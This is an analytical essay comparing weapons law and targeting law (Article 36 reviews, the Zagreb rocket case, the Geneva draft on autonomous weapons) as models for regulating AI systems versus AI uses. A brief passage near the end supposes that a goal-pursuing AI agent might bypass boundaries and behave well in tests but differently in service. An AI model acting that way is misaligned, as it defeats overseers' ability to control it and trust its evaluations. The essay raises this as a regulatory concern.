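# Should AI Risk Rules Target Dangerous Systems or Dangerous Uses?

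## Illegal weapons and illegal uses of weapons

Laws on the risks of artificial intelligence apply either to AI systems or to what people do with them. System rules cover an AI system because of what it is or can do, however it is used. Examples are a duty to test every model above a certain size and a ban on releasing a model that can design a new pathogen. Use rules forbid people to do particular things with AI, such as faking a candidate's voice before an election, whichever system they use. A legislator who wants to prevent a given harm has to choose one kind of rule or combine them, and the choice largely determines who must comply and how many harmless activities the law also restricts.

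Lawyers who work on war have faced the same choice since at least 1868, when a group of states met in St Petersburg and renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits what the parties to an armed conflict may do to one another and to civilians, and it binds both sides whoever started the fighting. It includes weapons law, which covers whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and targeting law, which covers whether a particular attack is lawful, whatever the weapon. An attacker has to comply with both. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this law, the weapon and the tactic must be permissible before the target is considered.

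### What makes a weapon unlawful

The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule chiefly protects soldiers. Since the law of war allows soldiers to kill each other, lawyers usually judge whether suffering is unnecessary by comparing it with the military advantage the weapon brings. For example, glass splinters from a shell are harder for a surgeon to find on an X-ray than steel ones, but this gives the attacker no advantage because either kind puts the wounded soldier out of the fight.

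Article 51(4) protects civilians by prohibiting indiscriminate attacks, which it defines in three parts. Part (a) covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, so a gunner who fires blindly into a town violates it even if the howitzer is accurate. Parts (b) and (c) concern the weapon itself. They cover attacks that use a means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or one whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if every use of it falls under (b) or (c).

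Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, gives balloon-borne bombs as an example under (b) and biological weapons under (c). Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons towards North America in 1944 and 1945, but the wind carried them, so the crews who launched them could not control whether they hit military targets or civilians. An army can aim a disease at a barracks, but, as the commentary in the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* explains, the effects then escape the army's control and may reach soldiers and civilians alike.

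Very few weapons fail this test. In the manual that Townley cites, the US Department of Defense asks whether a weapon's use would be illegal in all circumstances, and one can imagine a legal use for almost any weapon, such as attacking a military barracks in a desert with no civilians for miles. An army can use incendiary weapons, even though fire spreads, where there is nothing else to burn. Even a crude landmine can have limited effects if the army that lays it marks the field and uses it as a barrier.

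Some of the states that wrote Article 51(4) doubted that it prohibited any weapon as such. The paragraph refers to attacks, and the British delegation explained that it did not mean that some means of combat would be indiscriminate in all circumstances. The ICRC reads the text more strictly and derives from letter (b) a customary prohibition of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It acknowledges a difficulty with letter (c), since saying that a weapon's effects must stay within legal limits "begs the question as to what those limitations are". It concludes that, in practice, states have had in mind weapons whose effects nobody can control in time and space.

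This argument already extends to artificial intelligence in weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC (2026) argues that such a weapon is "potentially" indiscriminate by nature if machine learning lets its functioning change after activation, because the user can then no longer understand or predict what it will do. This objection is to the system itself, so a promise to use it carefully would not resolve it. The argument does not cover autonomous weapons that behave predictably.

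### What makes an attack unlawful

Targeting law has three main requirements. The principle of distinction, in Article 48 of the Protocol, requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances of the moment, offers a definite military advantage. A bridge that is a lawful target one day may therefore not be one a few days later. Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack can therefore be lawful even if the commander expects it to kill some civilians. Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must verify the target, choose the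 means and method that spare civilians as far as feasible, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

A rifle easily satisfies weapons law because a soldier can aim it at another soldier and usually hit nobody else. Aiming the same rifle at a farmer in a field is a war crime, and a court can rule that it is without questioning whether rifles are lawful. An officer using a balloon bomb may confirm that the target shipyard builds warships, wait for a favourable wind and warn the neighbouring town, but still cannot control where the bomb lands. Every precaution in Article 57 assumes that the user's choices affect who gets hurt, so when they do not, a court does not need to ask how careful the user was.

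### The nuclear opinion

In 1994, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Its answer was *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that is not binding but carries considerable authority. The Court accepted the principle behind weapons law, that states must never use weapons that are "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets", and called this one of the "intransgressible" principles of customary international law.

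The judges then declined to apply it fully. By eleven votes to three, they found no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such. The Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) also sets out a later finding that using them would "generally" be contrary to humanitarian law, but that the Court could not conclude definitively whether such use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with the very survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the President's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven who voted against it thought the Court too lenient because they considered the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance.

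The Court left two questions open, the first because it lacked the facts to decide. Some governments had argued that a small, "clean" nuclear weapon could lawfully be used far from any city, against a target like the desert barracks. The judges observed that none of those governments had specified the circumstances or shown that limited use would not escalate, and said they had no sufficient basis to rule. The second question was the exception for self-defence, which is odder because it depends only on the user's predicament, not on the weapon or the target. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (1997), a commentary whose title is the lawyers' term for a court's refusal to decide, called the opinion "somewhat disappointing if not entirely unexpected". The opinion is a sobering precedent for anyone who hopes to find dangerous things unlawful by applying a general test, because a test that gives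 no firm answer on a hydrogen bomb will not rule out much else. In 2017 a group of states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The rockets that hit Zagreb

Judges have also had trouble with far smaller weapons. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired rockets into Zagreb, the Croatian capital, on the orders of Milan Martić, president of the self-declared Republic of Serbian Krajina. The rockets killed seven people and injured 214. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Martić in 2007. The ICRC's casebook page *Rule 61 Decision*, named after an early ruling in the case, collects extracts from the judgments.

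The rocket was the M-87 Orkan, which is unguided. Each rocket carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet contained 420 steel pellets, for a total of about 121,000. The pellets were lethal within ten metres of a bomblet's explosion, and the bomblets from one rocket covered about two hectares. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, the Orkan may stray about a kilometre in any direction. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away. Martić's army reported that it had aimed at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport on the first day. It hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

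Within two sentences, the Trial Chamber faulted both the decision to fire the rocket at a city from that distance and the rocket itself. It first assessed this particular use, finding the Orkan incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance". It then concluded "for these reasons" that the Orkan "is an indiscriminate weapon", which classifies the weapon regardless of range. The judges held that this classification made the presence of military targets in Zagreb irrelevant. From it and Martić's knowledge of the rocket's effects, they also inferred that he had deliberately attacked civilians. The Appeals Chamber upheld this in 2008. It also remarked that whether an attack is defensive or offensive makes no legal difference, which is in tension with the self-defence exception in the nuclear opinion.

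The facts favour the narrower reading. The Trial Chamber recorded that the Orkan is primarily used against soldiers and armoured vehicles, and that its error grows with range. If the error grows roughly in proportion, a rocket launched from 25 kilometres would stray by about 500 metres. That is far too inaccurate for hitting a ministry, but may be tolerable against an armoured column in open country. Townley reads the judgment this way, as a case-by-case assessment of risk. Others leave the matter open. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the Orkan as unsuitable for populated areas in one heading and as an indiscriminate weapon in another, and the ICRC's casebook sets the question as a student exercise.

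Other weapons share the Orkan's problem. According to the ICRC (2020), many artillery, mortar and rocket systems now in service are so inaccurate that an attacker will find it difficult to direct them at a specific target in a populated area. What a weapon can do depends on where the user fires it from and what surrounds the target, so a finding about its nature always assumes some conditions of use and should state them.

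### Two ways to write a treaty

States can spare judges this work by setting rules for a weapon in advance. They have done so for several weapons in the protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and two of those protocols take opposite approaches.

Protocol IV, of 1995, prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. It also forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Applying the ban doesn't require weighing military advantage or counting civilians. Armies routinely use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and those can blind too, so the drafters made the ban depend on a device's purpose. Blinding as a side effect of legitimate use is not banned, although users must take feasible precautions against it. The narrow scope keeps the ban clear,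 but much depends on what the designer can plausibly claim to have intended.

Protocol III, of 1980, restricts where and how armies may use incendiary weapons but does not ban the weapons themselves. Armies may never use them to attack civilians, or drop them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. They may attack such a target with ground-launched incendiaries only if it is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions. The protocol does not protect soldiers in the open. It also still faces the problem of definition, because it covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. White phosphorus shells that an army classes as smoke munitions fall outside it, even though they burn people just as badly.

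A restriction on use can also forbid too much. When the United States joined Protocol III in 2009, it reserved the right to drop incendiaries on targets among civilians when it judged that they would do less harm than any other weapon. For example, high explosives might scatter biological agents stored in a city, while fire might destroy them.

### What each kind of ban costs

A ban on a weapon is easy to apply. An inspector or journalist who finds a blinding laser on a battlefield knows that something illegal has happened without knowing what anyone was aiming at. But such a ban also forbids harmless uses, such as firing a rocket at tanks on an empty plain. A ban on a use targets the wrongful act more precisely, but someone has to decide in each case whether that act occurred. Lawyers describe this as the choice between a bright line, which attaches a fixed result to a few easily recognised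 facts, and a standard such as reasonableness, which states the law's aim and leaves the rest to judgement.

Judging whether an attack was lawful takes evidence, and in war the attacker holds most of it. Townley points out that outsiders seldom see targeting data, so they can rarely show that an attack was unaimed or that its planners expected excessive harm. Judges have tried to get round this. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, an ICTY trial chamber presumed that shells landing within 200 metres of a lawful target had been aimed at it, and treated those that fell further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. The Appeals Chamber rejected the 200-metre standard, partly because no single figure could suit every gun and every situation.

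Townley worries that if the law on uses stays this hard to apply, the public will demand bans on whole classes of weapons, some of which have wholly appropriate uses. Something like that has happened with cluster munitions, which include the Orkan's bomblets. A treaty banning most of them opened for signature in December 2008, two months after Martić lost his appeal, and for its members the question that had troubled the judges no longer matters. Townley would prefer to judge certain categories of attack in advance, by their risk of being unlawful. He finds one such rule implicit in the work of the UN inquiry on Syria: "No barrel bombs from helicopters over populated areas." It specifies both a weapon and a setting, as the incendiary protocol does, and an observer can apply it without knowing what the pilot intended.

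### Models, systems and the people behind them

To ask the same questions about AI, one first has to know what the "thing" is, and the law is vague about it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, many of which just described the model as part of the system. The paper proposes workable definitions of both. A model consists of trained parameters, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and the architecture that arranges them. An AI system is the model plus everything built around it, which includes at least an interface for inputs and outputs and often tools, instructions and filters. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and the public used it through a system called ChatGPT.

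The boundary between a model and the application built on it affects how cases are decided. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it. In China, a court traced the problem to the application instead. It convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material, and placed no fault with the underlying model, because components the developers had added drew the material out.

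The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses an AI system in a product, service or decision, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with one. A single company can be both. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "providers", which also covers firms that market a system under their own name without having trained the model inside it. A developer that keeps its model's parameters private and offers access over the internet controls part of every system built on the model, and can refuse requests or cut off a customer. If it publishes the parameters, the model has open weights, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model, and the filters on its own service don't apply to other people's copies.

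Weapons law corresponds to system rules, and targeting law to use rules. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) apply the law of war directly to AI models. They argue that architecture and training compute do not make a model a weapon, but that it can become one if somebody develops, modifies or deploys it for military effect. Their definition of weaponisation covers "intentional employment or objective immediate capability", so it supports both kinds of rule. The capability part works as a system rule because it covers a system that can design novel pathogens, whatever its developer intended. The analogy with weapons is weaker for general-purpose models. Weapons exist to do damage, whereas these models are used mostly for code and correspondence, so hardly any of them could fail a test that asks whether every possible use is unlawful. A lawmaker who wants to restrict a model as such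 will have to argue instead, much as the drafters of the laser protocol did, that this class of system threatens enough harm and offers little enough benefit to be worth giving up.

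## Reviewing whether a system is unlawful in itself

The judges in the Zagreb case ruled on the Orkan rocket twelve years after it had killed people in the city. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires an earlier review. Every state that has joined the treaty must determine, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry, and no outside body checks the result.

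The article sets out no review procedure. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), written for the ICRC, supplied much of one by drawing on the rules of the few governments that had published theirs.

### What a state reviews, and when

The duty covers weapons in the widest sense, including non-lethal weapons, off-the-shelf purchases, old designs that are new to the buyer, and weapons already in service that an army has modified so that they work differently. It also covers how the army plans to use them, so the reviewer reads the tactics and rules of engagement as well as the weapon's design.

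The duty can also cover equipment that is not itself a weapon, as a "means of warfare", if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, classes Israel's Lavender system as such a means. Lavender searches data and marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, which human analysts then check. The duty does not cover software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers must first decide whether a piece of targeting software is an integral part of the weapon.

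A state that makes its own weapons should review a design at the concept stage, again as it builds and tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's findings. In both cases, the state should review the weapon again if new evidence emerges about how it performs.

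Software makes it harder to say when a weapon has changed enough to need another review. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as when a program that passively guards an army's network gains the ability to pursue intruders onto the intruders' own network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia's defence department plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The two approaches would differ a great deal for a system whose maker updates it every few weeks.

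### The questions in order

The reviewer first asks whether any treaty or customary rule that binds the state specifically bans or restricts the weapon. A laser designed to blind fails at this step. If no specific rule applies, the reviewer considers the general ones: the prohibitions of unnecessary suffering and of indiscriminate weapons, the rule of proportionality, and a ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

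Lawand adds a last step for weapons that no existing rule covers. The reviewer should ask whether the weapon offends "the principles of humanity" or "the dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899. Buchan disagrees, arguing that states have not treated the clause as a separate test and that reviewers should use it only to interpret other rules. A reviewer who accepts Lawand's last step could reject an autonomous weapon that kills only lawful targets, on the ground that no machine should make the decision to kill.

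Lawyers need other experts to help answer these questions. Engineers supply a technical description and test results, including the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether its effects stay limited in time and space. Doctors estimate how large the wounds will be, how many victims will die, and whether a field hospital could treat the survivors. Environmental scientists estimate how long any damage will last. Lawand recommends that the reviewer have the power to order further tests, and argues that the purchase should stop if the reviewer finds the weapon illegal.

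Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, which the army then writes into its rules of engagement, or demand changes to the design. A reviewer could have approved the Orkan for use against armour in open country but prohibited firing it at cities. The procedure therefore produces a system rule for the few weapons that fail outright and use rules for many of the others.

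### Normal or expected use

A reviewer has to assess only the weapon's "normal or expected use", because, as the ICRC's commentary quoted by Lawand says, "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited". A rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. The expected use is broader than the designer's purpose because it depends on what the army will actually do. If the manufacturer's brochure describes tank battles but the officers intend to shell towns, the reviewer has to assess the weapon's use against towns.

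The same phrase limits the argument that an army could lawfully use almost any weapon against a barracks in the desert. A reviewer who looks at expected use can set aside a lawful use that nobody plans, just as he sets aside a misuse. A weapon whose only planned use is unlawful is not, strictly speaking, unlawful in itself, but the planned use is reason enough for the army not to buy it.

### How many states do this

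More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. In 2006, Lawand had written procedures from six countries, and France and the United Kingdom had told the ICRC that they conducted reviews under instructions they did not release. More countries may conduct reviews, since governments tend to keep them secret, but Buchan concludes that many parties probably do not meet their obligation to review new weapons.

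The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but review weapons anyway. The American procedure dates from 1974, three years before the treaty. The US government describes its reviews as policy and denies that customary law requires them. Article 36 has a poor record, even though it imposes little burden and leaves the final decision to the state concerned. A legislator who copies it for AI developers should not expect self-assessment to work better unless someone checks that it happens.

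### Reviewing an autonomous weapon

Buchan gives several reasons why AI makes autonomous weapons hard to review. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may reflect luck more than a reliable method. The training data may be incomplete or biased. A system that keeps learning after the review may later behave in ways the reviewer never saw. An enemy can also cause a system to misidentify a target, for example by altering the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

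He would require the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to allow it only for defence, in stable surroundings or under direct human control. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to bar it from the battlefield.

One of Buchan's examples is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when driving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately when driving fast over rough ground in bad weather. Buchan would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist, so whether they may lawfully use the vehicle on a given day could depend on the weather forecast.

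Such conditions need to be specific, because AI can fail where people would expect it to work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that performance often drops quickly outside the conditions a model was trained on. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Training on varied landscapes does not fully solve this. If engineers test a weapon only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing until a war starts.

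### The Geneva draft

States have been trying to agree on common rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the protocols on lasers and incendiaries. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has met in Geneva since 2017. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, borrows directly from weapons law. It prohibits states "in all circumstances" from using autonomous weapons that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, "inherently indiscriminate", or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law).

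Even this ban is worded as a ban on use. It covers weapons because of what they are, but a state could build one and store it without violating the ban. Under a separate paragraph, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. Anyone drafting a system rule for AI must likewise decide which systems the rule covers and which acts it forbids. Training a model, keeping it, publishing its parameters and running it for customers are different acts, and a ban on one does not automatically extend to the others.

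The next prohibition in the draft depends on the situation. States may not use autonomous weapons if they cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". A state might therefore be allowed to use a drone over a naval battle but not to use the same drone over a market.

Most of the text concerns weapons that pass both tests. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and make sure that somebody can deactivate it in time. They should also limit what types of target it can attack, how long and over what area it can operate, and how many attacks it can carry out alone. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. States should review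 the weapon's legality, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it selects targets. That is closer to Buchan's position than to Australia's.

None of this necessarily requires a person to approve each attack. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the September 2026 session that the references to judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. The wording allows this reading. If control only has to be "context-appropriate", a commander can exercise much less of it over a weapon sent against ships in open water than over one sent into a town. But governments can also agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what it requires.

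### What changed in 2026

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported in January that some participants regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The chair's July draft included requirements on all three and on explainability. It also dropped the December text's instruction that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understands as things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

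The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the July draft as a basis for a treaty but recommends restoring this restriction. Its example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to its ordinary route. The bus could be a lawful target when the commander launches the weapon but a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes. A tank does not change status in this way, so this risk is much lower.

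The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating the law, since its targets may be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its proposed wording would make it unlawful to "develop and use" systems triggered by the presence of a person, whether because of their design or how they are used. This system rule goes further than the one in the draft. It would ban a whole class of weapons based on a feature that an inspector could look for, even if a particular model proved accurate.

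Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the September session, welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations. The group adopted its final report by consensus early that month. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported it.

States had agreed on a text, but not on whether to be bound by it. At the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition blocked treaty negotiations. On 21 November the conference instead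 gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

Russia has a point about the first prohibition. The law of war already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not, so repeating this for one technology adds little beyond emphasis. The argument is weaker against the perimeter and the time limit, because existing treaties do not spell them out. It does not apply to the ICRC's proposal on weapons that target people, because that would be new law.

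### A targeting classifier in two places

Whatever legal form the ban takes, lawyers will have to decide which systems are inherently indiscriminate. In an example with invented figures, an autonomous weapon contains a classifier, a program that labels objects as military or civilian. It correctly labels 95% of military objects and mislabels 2% of civilian ones as military. An army considers using the weapon on a stretch of front line, where 90% of the objects are military, and in a city, where one in 1,000 is.

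| | Front line | City |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in view | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Military objects | 9,000 | 100 |
| Military objects flagged | 8,550 | 95 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 20 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.8% | 4.5% |

At the front, the weapon would attack one civilian object for every 430 or so things it hit. In the city, it would attack 21 civilian objects for every military one. The software and its error rates are the same in both places. The share of flagged objects that are military is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all objects that are military, s is the share of military objects that the classifier flags, and f is the share of civilian objects that it flags by mistake. Only s and f describe the classifier, while p depends on the setting and differs by a factor of 900 between the front and the city.

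The law of war sets no minimum percentage, and proportionality depends on the harm as well as the number of mistakes. But it is hard to see how a commander could defend the second attack, or why a reviewer should forbid the first on these figures alone. The perimeter and time limits in the Geneva draft work partly by letting the commander choose p.

No ordinary error rate would make the classifier fail in every setting, because it would have to do badly even where almost everything is military. If 99 out of 100 objects in a place were military, a device that flagged objects by tossing a coin would still be right about 99 out of 100 of the objects it flagged. Failure in every setting would have to come from something other than the error rate. For example, the commander could lose control of the setting because the weapon doesn't stay where it was sent, like the Japanese balloons, or because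 its payload spreads, like a disease.

A third possibility is that nobody can predict the error rates. In the example, s and f are the same in both places, but the forest and desert case suggests they would differ in reality. If the weapon also keeps learning, f might be 2% in the test and 30% a week into the war, and the reviewer could not write a condition that would still hold. This is why the ICRC calls some such weapons potentially indiscriminate by nature, and it is the strongest argument for a system rule here. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons needs a cut-off that nobody has set. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm. The manufacturer could also switch off the learning and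 resubmit the weapon.

Weapons that target people raise a separate difficulty because a place with no civilians may still contain people whom the law protects. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands gains that protection within seconds. The desert barracks example therefore supports the lawfulness of an anti-personnel system less than that of a system that attacks only tanks, although tank crews can surrender too.

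### When does an AI model count as a weapon?

Outside the armed forces, a regulator first has to decide which AI systems deserve anything like a weapons review. Gupta and Reddie offer their definition of weaponisation for this purpose. It requires that a system be intentionally used, or have the "objective immediate capability", to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to give an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially help achieve either.

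The definition includes capability because intent is hard to prove, and proof often comes too late for prevention. The word "immediate" excludes systems that might only become dangerous one day. A crop-monitoring model does not count if it would need substantial retraining to find military targets, but it does if a minor modification would be enough. The definition applies to models of any size. Gupta and Reddie point to Ukrainian military models that are roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and would fall outside any rule based on computing power.

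The definition depends on tests of what a system can do, much as Article 36 depends on technical performance data. For chemical weapons, evaluators would ask a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, rather than just describe a nerve agent, and score the result for predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility. For hacking, they would put the model in an isolated environment with vulnerable software and measure how fast and how often it produces a working attack. Under the proposal, evaluators would be independent of the companies whose products they test. Article 36 does not require a ministry buying a weapon to use independent evaluators.

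"Objective immediate capability" is a property of the system, yet they conclude that governments should regulate AI systems "based on their intended use and foreseeable effects", and these two standards can conflict. Suppose a company trains a model that can design a new pathogen, and keeps it on an isolated computer where three vaccine researchers use it. The model is weaponised under the capability standard, but its intended use is medical and its foreseeable effects are modest while it stays on that computer. A regulator who followed the first standard would step in as soon as the model met it, while one who followed the second might wait until the company proposed to give more people access.

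Reading the conclusion in context removes part of the tension. Gupta and Reddie contrast effects with the hardware used for training, and what a system can do is good evidence of what will happen once people have it. The two standards nearly coincide for a model with open weights, because strangers will foreseeably use whatever abilities it has, but they diverge when the developer controls access. Gupta and Reddie seem to accept this elsewhere, since they would exclude a large model used for benign purposes if there were no credible way to misuse it.

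Their definition works better when applied in two steps. A capability test can identify the systems that need review, and their foreseeable effects, given who will have access and under what safeguards, can then determine the restrictions. Article 36 reviews already work roughly this way when a reviewer approves a dangerous weapon with conditions. A ban based on the definition alone would cover many systems, because a system that finds unknown software flaws counts as weaponised even if its owner uses it only to repair them.

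### Where the analogy with weapons breaks down

Much of the Article 36 procedure would suit AI models well. A regulator could review models before release, check specific prohibitions before general ones, consult outside experts, attach conditions to approval, and review models again after a major change. The procedure's central legal test and the duty to apply it transfer less easily.

The main problem is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A weapons reviewer can read the army's doctrine to learn what a rocket is for. Customers use the same language model for tax returns, love letters and software, and next month they will use it for something else. A reviewer who asked about "normal or expected use" would find all this harmless and approve the model, because Article 36 reviews do not consider misuse. Excluding misuse is sensible for weapons, since soldiers act under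 orders and the army can discipline those who disobey. For general AI, rare misuse is one of the main dangers, because a model can be unsafe even if only one user in ten million wants help with a pathogen.

Including every possible misuse would be no better, because any capable model could help somebody do something illegal, so none would pass. Weapons law avoids this problem by considering only a weapon's "normal or expected" use. A law on AI models therefore has to list the misuses that count, such as help with biological weapons, which the general rules of weapons law don't do. It also has to specify how much help is too much.

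The law of war also generally does not bind a company that trains a chatbot in peacetime. According to the GGE on LAWS, the law's obligations fall on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals. Article 36 reaches private manufacturers only through a government, for example when a ministry pays for the research or, as Buchan argues, when officials examine a weapon before granting an export licence. He adds that states must stop private firms on their territory from supplying weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. But a firm that sells a writing assistant to accountants has no reason to submit it to a defence ministry. Governments can also end a rocket project by refusing to buy, because they are the main lawful customers, but no single customer has that power over a general-purpose model. Legislators would have to create a duty to submit models for review, a body to review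 them and a right for that body to inspect the company.

Finally, a conventional weapon does not pursue goals. Engineers can measure how often a rocket misses or a fuse fails on a test range and expect similar errors in war. The contrast is less sharp for autonomous weapons, which Blanchard and colleagues define as artificial agents able to change their internal states to achieve a given goal. Even so, the Geneva draft's safeguards assume that the weapon will not work against them. The draft calls for a boundary and an off switch to guard against a machine that attacks the wrong vehicle.

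A general AI agent that pursues a goal for days, with access to tools and networks, might bypass a boundary that blocks its progress. It might also behave well in tests and differently in service, in which case a good test record would be weak evidence of how it will behave. Reviewers of a rocket do not face this kind of loss of control. The user may have given the agent a lawful instruction, so a rule on uses would have little to forbid, and a reviewer would need evidence of how the system behaves when nobody intends harm.

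## Writing a rule on AI systems: what should trigger it

A law that requires developers to submit dangerous models for review must specify which models it covers. A rule's trigger is the property that brings a system or company under it. Legislators have passed or proposed rules with four kinds of trigger: a system's intended purpose, the amount of computation used to train it, its capabilities, and how much its developer spends.

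A good trigger applies to the dangerous systems and to few others. Developers also need to know whether it applies to them in time to comply. A duty to take precautions during training is of little use if nobody can tell until afterwards whether it applied. A developer knows its budget before training begins but may not know what the model can do until months later.

### Tools made for abuse

British law already made it illegal to create, possess or share images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, but it did not cover the models that produce them. Offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses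 of 128 named victims.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a file of model parameters and a website that runs the model for paying customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty.

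This is a purpose test, like the one in the treaty on blinding lasers. Prosecutors can infer the model's purpose from the pictures its maker trained it on, or from how the seller advertised it. They do not have to measure its abilities or show that it ever produced an image. The guilt of later owners also depends on the maker's purpose, so someone who downloads an adapted model commits the offence even without running it, unless they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for long.

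A rule this strict also covers people who study the tools in order to stop them. The Act therefore gives defences to people who investigate crime, to the intelligence services and to Ofcom, the online safety regulator. A separate provision lets a minister authorise other organisations to hold the generators for testing. Any rule that bans possessing a system needs similar exceptions so that evaluators can legally test it.

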